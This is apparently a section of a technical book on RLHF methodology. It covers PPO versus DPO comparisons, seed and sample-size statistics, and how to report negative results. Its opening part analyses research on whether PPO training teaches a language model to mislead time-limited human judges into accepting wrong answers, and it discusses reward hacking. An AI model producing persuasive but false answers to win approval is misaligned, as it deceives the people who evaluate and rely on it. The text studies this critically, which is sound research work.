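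The argument about hurried judges has some merit. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,750 words, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators had only three minutes. *QuALITY* selected its hard questions by checking that people could not answer them under strict time limits. But a hurried person can still search the passage for a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The task-specific reward model also learned from judgments that people had made without a time limit.

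Wen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which judges also worked without the story but had help. Khan and colleagues' judges saw which quotations were genuine and could question the model. Human judges were right 78% of the time with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports 74% accuracy with a human adviser and 84% when two people argued opposite sides.

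Khan and colleagues' results also independently support the original worry. When they sampled many arguments from a lone adviser and kept the most persuasive, a language-model judge became less accurate, even with verified quotations. This selection did not involve PPO, so a fault in PPO cannot explain the drop in accuracy. However, they had assigned the adviser its answer, whereas a policy trained with PPO can argue for the correct answer if it can find it.

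The defense of truncation is weaker. The fact that libraries often shorten long inputs doesn't make it normal to train on a task where seven-eighths of the questions have lost the text needed to answer them. Whether the 482-token limit is a bug depends partly on what Wen and colleagues intended, but readers need to know about it either way to judge whether the setup was standard.

### What would settle the question

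Wen and colleagues' broad claim holds only if the missing information is typical of RLHF, or at least didn't affect the result. Neither condition is necessary for the narrower claim that people accepted more wrong answers after PPO against a reward that could not check the truth. Their human study supports that claim well, and the re-examination doesn't contradict it. The programming result also holds up better than the reading results, since most problem descriptions were complete. However, it rests on only ten evaluators, and the test of whether their error rates had risen gave a p-value of 0.049.

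Chandna and colleagues' argument depends on two assumptions that their rerun didn't test. The first is that a policy able to find the truth will learn to tell it, and won't also become more persuasive when it is wrong. The second is that a policy can't mislead people without first exploiting the reward model, which would mean that a run without visible reward hacking needs no human study.

To settle the dispute, an experiment would keep the model, prompts and PPO settings fixed and change only who sees the story. People would then judge the model's answers from before and after training, with the original three-minute limit.

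| Policy sees | Reward model sees | What a higher false positive rate would support |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story | Whole story | RLHF can teach a model to mislead even with complete inputs |
| Whole story | No story | A judge who cannot check is enough to cause it |
| First 482 tokens | Whole story | A policy that cannot know the answer is enough to cause it |
| First 482 tokens | No story | The original result also occurs in a newer model |

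If the rate rose only in the last row, the original effect would require both faults. If it also rose in the first row, the effect would require neither, though the faults might still make it larger.

The human study would need more questions because a more accurate policy leaves fewer wrong answers to judge. With 49% accuracy before PPO and 72% after, both versions would be wrong on only 14% of questions if their errors were unrelated. Finding 100 such questions would require testing about 700, compared with the original 250. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs used eight A100 GPUs for about three days, so running three seeds in each of the four conditions would take about 36 days on the same machine.

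## What it takes to show that a method has failed

The dispute over misleading answers was partly about how much a few runs with one setup can show about RLHF in general. The same problem arises whenever PPO gives a poor result, because the result can support claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This run failed | A measurement below a level set beforehand |
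| This implementation fails | Repeated failures with the same code and settings and different seeds |
| The method fails within this tuning budget | Failures throughout a stated search over settings, with code that passes its tests |
| The method cannot work | An argument that covers every possible setting |

Experiments can't show that a method cannot work, because they try only some of the settings. A calculation sometimes can show this. For example, the slopes worked out in the section on unit tests show that when the KL estimate k1 is part of the loss, it doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model on average, whatever the value of β. One well-checked success is enough to refute the claim that a method cannot work.

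### From a failed run to a failed method

A training run tests the method together with the code, the settings, the reward, the data and the way of measuring success. If the run fails, at least one of these is at fault, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

Suppose we think a method has an 80% chance of being able to work on some task, and that there is a 50% chance of a bug or a bad setting that would ruin the run anyway. If the run fails, the chance that the method can work falls only to

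0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67%

If earlier tests have reduced the chance of a ruinous bug or setting to 10%, the same failure lowers the probability that the method works to 29%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why testing has to come first, because a failure is much stronger evidence against the method when we have good reason to trust the program.

To get from a failed run to a claim about the method, we need six premises.

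| Premise | Check |
|---|---|
| The code is correct | Unit tests, known-answer runs and a comparison with a trusted implementation |
| The tuning was fair | A search over the settings that matter, with the best values inside the range and not at its edge |
| The reward and data allow success | Complete inputs, and better responses from best-of-n sampling with the same reward model |
| There were enough seeds | The result of every seed, with an interval for the failure rate |
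| The measure is valid | An independent judge, one evaluation script for all models, and enough examples |
| The baselines had equal tuning | A similar number of trials, or similar compute, for each method |

The truncated stories in the previous section broke the premise about data, since no algorithm could have learned to answer most of those questions.

Best-of-n sampling is a useful check because it needs no policy training. If an independent judge prefers the highest-scoring of 16 responses to an ordinary one, the reward model tends to score better responses higher, and the starting model can already write them. PPO should then be able to improve the policy too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare reward models. On benchmarks that need long answers, choosing the best of 16 raised the average by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter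 reward model and by 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But after PPO, the averages over the paper's full set of benchmarks were 62.2 with the smaller reward model and 62.8 with the larger. The two sets of benchmarks differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but PPO seems to have used little of the larger reward model's advantage.

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. If we run one method with 27 settings and keep the best score, that score will be about two standard deviations above the method's average. If the standard deviation between settings is 2 points, an equally good baseline that ran only once will score about 4 points lower on average.

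The way models are evaluated can even reverse the result. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its starting model by 16.7 points under greedy decoding. With thinking mode switched on for both models, the trained model scored 23.6 points lower than the starting model, averaged over four seeds.

Researchers ran into these problems before they used PPO on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from code details such as reward scaling, not from clipping, its supposed main improvement.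 A difference in results between two methods may therefore come from how they were implemented.

### How many seeds

If half of all seeds fail, researchers who run only one seed are equally likely to miss the problem or to see a failure and wrongly report that the method never works. The table gives the probability that every seed in a study succeeds.

| True failure rate | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
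|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Even five failures out of five leave a lot of room for doubt. A method that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail all five times in about one study in 20.

Two of Huang and colleagues' four runs with the smallest model failed. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 7% to 93%. Suppose someone changed a setting and the next four runs all succeeded. If the change had no effect, two failures among the eight runs would both fall on the same side of the change 43% of the time, so this would be weak evidence of a fix. Keeping only the best of three seeds, as Lin and colleagues did, hides the failure rate.

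When all runs finish normally and we want to compare their average scores, the number of seeds needed for each method is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference we want to detect. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verma measured a σ of about 5 percentage points in GRPO-type training. With that σ, each method needs 16 seeds to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 98 for 2 points. Anyone training with PPO has to measure σ for their own setup, using repeated runs with the same settings, because the variation between checkpoints of a single run is a different quantity.

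Few projects can run 98 seeds. Reducing σ helps a great deal, because the number of seeds depends on its square. In one of Verma's comparisons, a setup with a third of the spread needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. A project that can't run enough seeds or reduce σ can still report a small difference, as long as it doesn't present it as established.

### How many examples

A score also varies with the choice of evaluation examples. A win rate or accuracy p measured on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

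| Examples | Standard error near 50% | 95% interval | Standard error of a difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3 points | ±16.3 | 11.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 | 3.2 |

The last column treats the two measurements as independent. Testing both models on the same examples and comparing their results on each one usually gives a smaller error.

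The search-agent runs in Verma's 2026 book show how an evaluation that is too small can mislead. Verma first chose among checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. The preferred checkpoint, from step 750 of version 5, scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions and 41.7% on a set of search queries. With 500 questions from each dataset, its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%. Some neighboring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking, though version 5 remained the best of the five versions. These were accuracies under GRPO-type training, but small samples make PPO win rates unreliable in the same way.

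A fall was likely because Verma had picked the checkpoint with the highest score. If ten equally good checkpoints each answered a different set of 36 questions, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. The error is smaller when all checkpoints answer the same questions, but the highest score is still too high on average. A checkpoint chosen on one set of questions therefore needs a new set for its final score.

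Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of version 5 gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the 7.7-point gap. Verma suspects a difference in the question files, tool description, answer scoring, checkpoint or search system, but has not resolved the discrepancy. The ranking was the same in both evaluations, and no claim in the book depends on the absolute score.

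Testing on more examples can't replace training with more seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, one run tested on 500 examples has a total standard error of 5.5 points. Testing it on 5,000 examples only reduces this to 5.0, while averaging four seeds on the original 500 reduces it to 3.4.

### How DPO avoids PPO

The comparison between PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a good example of how these premises affect a verdict. DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no critic. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which was derived in the section on collapse, and solves it for the score:

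r(y) = β log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

Putting this into the reward model's loss gives

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) ] − β log[ π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻) ] )

Z cancels because it is the same for both responses. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the difference inside the brackets is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

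In theory, PPO and DPO therefore have the same optimal policy. If PPO earns less reward than DPO at the same KL, it has failed to reach a policy that scores higher on its own objective. The cause must be in the code, the settings or how the algorithm searches.

### The 2023 claim

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported in *Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO matched or beat PPO on three tasks. The evidence against PPO was quite different on each.

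The DPO paper's most controlled test trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The test used four KL targets for PPO and four values of β for DPO. DPO earned more reward at every KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The researchers put some effort into PPO, normalizing rewards, tuning its settings and using 1,024 samples per step. These results support the claim that PPO did worse than DPO within a modest tuning budget on a small, simple task.

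The Reddit summary experiments used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling temperature. The paper describes no PPO search for this task like the one for movie reviews, but DPO had little tuning either. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With a sample of 272, that is 2.7 standard errors above an even split, but the evidence is a bit weaker than this suggests because different raters sometimes judged the same pair.

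For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model instead of training one, and couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. This shows only that one checkpoint was poor. They seem to have recognized this, because they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for good PPO, and DPO performed about as well.

### Two replies in 2024

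Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much a PPO result can depend on settings. They trained the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama on APPS programming problems, with a reward of 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved. Each PPO row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

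| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Add advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Add larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Add a slowly moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The final version of PPO beat the supervised model at every difficulty level, but someone who had stopped after the second row would have concluded that PPO halves a model's ability to solve introductory problems.

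It is debatable whether PPO with the last change is still the same method. With a moving reference model, the KL penalty no longer measures the distance from the starting policy, so the policy can drift much further. PPO had already beaten the supervised model without this change, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the change.

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a fundamental weakness. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives response C. The only comparison in the data ranks A above B. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B, and it reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is 0. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss. PPO's KL penalty rules out this policy, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives a response the reference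 model never gives.

The example proves that DPO can have bad solutions, but not that training will reach them. It also violates the 2023 theory's assumption that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. If C's probability were tiny instead of zero, DPO's loss would still not account for C, but PPO could then favor C too if the reward model overrated it enough.

Xu and colleagues' own experiments are open to the objection they raised in defense of PPO. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, DPO solved 0% and wrote meaningless code, while the supervised model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The fall from 15.2% to zero suggests that the DPO run needed debugging. They searched over batch sizes for DPO and tested several values of β on other tasks, but they report no search over its learning rate, so the result supports a claim only about DPO with limited tuning.

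On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's for 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's for 30, with 28 ties. Without the ties, PPO's share is 1.4 standard errors above an even split, so chance could easily explain the difference. Human raters preferred PPO's response for 45 prompts and DPO's for 29, with 26 ties, which puts PPO 1.9 standard errors above an even split. The evidence for PPO is much stronger on programming than on dialogue.

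Ivison and colleagues compared the methods more evenly. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. In pilot experiments, they tried three learning rates and three values of β for DPO. For PPO, they tried four values of β, different batch sizes and different numbers of passes over the data. PPO had the higher average score across 11 benchmarks for all five datasets. Its lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7.

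They report that this difference is statistically significant, and the five gaps give a t-statistic of 3.0, above the 2.8 needed. But the difference is small compared with other variation in the paper. One PPO setup averages 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a comparison of training times. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. Averaged over the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by 0.2 points.

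The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, makes the same point in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. The team wanted to test private reports from industry that PPO beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". They didn't find a gap that large, but nobody had told them which benchmarks the reports referred to. Lambert also describes the PPO models as wordy and "a little unhinged" despite their high scores on AlpacaEval, which automatically compares a model's answers with another model's.

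In a later test with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the averages were 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO, although one sentence in the paper reports DPO as higher. A larger reward model raised PPO's average to 65.8. Adding more mathematics and programming prompts then lowered it to 58.9, with the biggest drops in reasoning, from 60.8 to 40.6, and truthfulness, from 72.8 to 62.4. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points. Because only one of the two runs dropped this much, researchers should repeat the experiment with new seeds before attributing the drop to the added prompts.

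### The 2025 comparison

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using the two-billion-parameter Gemma model. It tested each algorithm with 27 combinations of settings: three learning rates, three strengths of the KL term and three values of one setting specific to the algorithm. It listed IPO (a relative of DPO), DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n training as the consistent top performers, but not PPO.

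With a larger Gemma model as the judge, PPO beat the supervised model in 58% of comparisons on summaries and 59% on dialogue, while DPO beat it in 69% on both. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference between PPO and DPO is about 4.8 points, so each gap is a little over two standard errors. The results table doesn't report the spread between seeds.

The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a method that truly won every comparison would score about 70% on average. GRPO scored 75% on summaries, so either chance raised its score or the judge's errors favored its outputs. Random errors would also shrink the measured gap between two methods, so DPO's true lead could be larger than 11 points.

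Giving PPO and DPO the same number of trials doesn't necessarily tune them equally well, because PPO also trains a critic and so has more settings that matter. PPO's third setting in the grid was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. The grid didn't cover the critic's learning rate or the batch size, which had made a large difference for Xu and colleagues. PPO's best temperature was 2, the highest tried, on both summarization tasks, and its best learning rate was the lowest tried on two of the three tasks. Because these values lie at the edge of the grid, better ones may lie outside it. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might give better results than their broad survey.

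### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Tuning | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Pythia | PPO tuned for reviews; downloaded PPO model for dialogue; little DPO tuning | True reward; GPT-4 and people | DPO equal or better |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, CodeLlama 7B to 34B | Several PPO changes; mainly batch size for DPO | Program tests; reward model, GPT-4 and people | PPO better, especially on code |
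| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, Llama 3 8B | Pilot searches for both | 11 benchmarks | PPO better by 0.7 points on average |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 27 settings for each method | Win rate on 200 prompts | DPO better by 10 to 11 points |

The name "DPO" refers to different procedures in these studies. In 2023 it meant training on a fixed set of comparisons. Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during DPO training, so the model could learn from its own current responses, as it does in PPO. Xu and colleagues tested both kinds. When they repeatedly sampled new responses and labeled them with a reward model, DPO's share of safe responses rose from 71.8% to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's. The 2025 result therefore doesn't overturn the 2024 findings about DPO on fixed data.

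The settings used under the name "PPO" varied just as much. Batches of 64 harmed Xu and colleagues' programming runs, but Ivison and colleagues used that batch size for their main results, on different tasks and with a learning rate one tenth as high. A setting that harms one project can be the right choice in another, so a failure with one set of values is only weak evidence against the method.

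The type of reward probably matters too. PPO's largest lead was on programming problems, where tests can check each new program the policy writes. On chat and summaries, a learned reward model limits how much PPO can gain from new responses, and there PPO either led by less or was behind.

None of these studies shows that either method cannot work. They do refute the claim that PPO is generally worse than DPO on fixed data, since two groups got better results from PPO than from DPO after tuning it. The 2025 study supports the narrower conclusion that several simpler methods are likely to do better than PPO with a two-billion-parameter model and 27 trials. That conclusion may matter more to a small team.

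### When to stop

Researchers can always try one more setting, so they have to choose a stopping rule before they see the results. A written plan should state the main measure, the smallest improvement worth having, the settings to search, the number of seeds, the total compute and how to count runs that crash.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results can determine which method appears best. Verma compared several ways of stabilizing a mixture-of-experts model. A combination of methods led in validation accuracy at step 40, but GSPO reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. Both rankings were accurate, so either one could have been used to name a winner.

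Repeatedly checking for significance causes a similar problem. If we add seeds in five equal batches and test at the 5% level after each batch, two identical methods will appear to differ in about 14% of studies. A plan should either fix the number of seeds or use a stricter threshold for each early test.

One reasonable plan is to run each of 27 settings once, then run the best three with five new seeds each, for a total of 42 runs. The new seeds are needed because the selected settings' first scores are partly luck. One of Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs took 60 hours, so 42 would take 105 days on the same hardware. Collecting responses in batches of 512 cut the time per run to 12 hours, which would reduce the total to 21 days, but it lowered their average score by 0.6 points. That is nearly as large as PPO's average lead over DPO, so using a faster version of PPO could change the conclusion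 about which method is better.

Each further round of random search also helps less. If the scores of different settings follow a normal distribution, going from 9 trials to 27 raises the expected best score by about 0.5 standard deviations, and going from 27 to 81 adds about 0.4. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the second step takes 54 more runs and gains less than one point. If the method is still 5 points behind the baseline, more random search probably won't close the gap, but a specific idea about what is wrong might.

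Stopping a run too early can make a working method look like a failure. In Verma's runs, the reward trailed real improvement by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps were very weak evidence of failure. The delay will differ in other projects, so a stopping rule should be based on a delay measured in the same project.

### Excusing every failure as a bug

Defending a method against every negative result is also a mistake. Someone can always suggest an undiscovered bug or an untried learning rate as the cause, but if no result could count against PPO, the claim that it works would have no content.

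When a PPO run fails, blaming something other than the method justifies spending more compute only if the explanation includes a specific fault and a prediction of what fixing it will change. The idea that an untrained critic was making PPO fail on long reasoning problems met this standard, and pretraining the critic did stop the early drop in response length. "The hyperparameters were probably wrong" doesn't meet it until somebody says which ones and in which direction. If the predicted improvement doesn't appear, the failure should count more against the method than it did before.

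A failure is much stronger evidence against a method if it recurs in independently written code. In the earlier example, a failed run in well-tested code lowered the probability that the method works to 29%. A second failure, in a program with an independent 10% chance of a serious bug, would lower it to 4%. Rerunning the first program would add much less evidence, because any bug in it would still be there.

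Researchers should put the same effort into debugging and tuning every method they compare. If they spend months repairing PPO but accept DPO's first bad result, the comparison reflects their preferences as much as the algorithms' performance. Whether PPO could eventually outperform DPO may not matter for a practical decision. If PPO needs ten times the tuning to gain less than a point, choosing DPO is reasonable, and the report can give the extra tuning as the reason.

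### Reporting a negative result

A negative report should state its claim at the strength that the evidence supports. Here is an invented example:

> With this code, PPO did not improve the win rate by more than 2 points in any of 27 settings. We ran the best three with five new seeds each and tested every policy on 2,000 new prompts. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model improved the win rate by 6 points.

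A reader can tell from this that the reward allowed some improvement and that the failure wasn't confined to one seed. The full report should add:

- The range of every setting in the search, and which best values were at an edge.
- The number of runs that started, crashed or stopped early, with the result of every seed.
- The results of the unit tests and known-answer runs, with the exact versions of the code and libraries.
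- The tuning and compute for each baseline.
- The evaluation prompts, the sampling settings, the judge's measured accuracy and some ordinary responses.

Showing that a method has failed requires a confidence interval, because "no significant difference" can mean that the study was too small. A win rate of 50% on 36 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. A study can claim that a method gives no useful improvement only if the whole interval lies below the smallest improvement worth having.

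Saved checkpoints and logs let other people test explanations that didn't occur to the original researchers. Chandna and colleagues could find the missing story text only because they had the original code and starting checkpoint.

Later evidence may change the verdict, and the original report should then carry a visible correction. When Verma applied the seed calculation to earlier claims in the same project, one held up and another became stronger. A third, that training with 4-bit weights lost no quality, had rested on a single seed, and Verma retracted it. Verma recommends marking such retractions instead of quietly changing the old number, so readers can see which claims have survived a second check.
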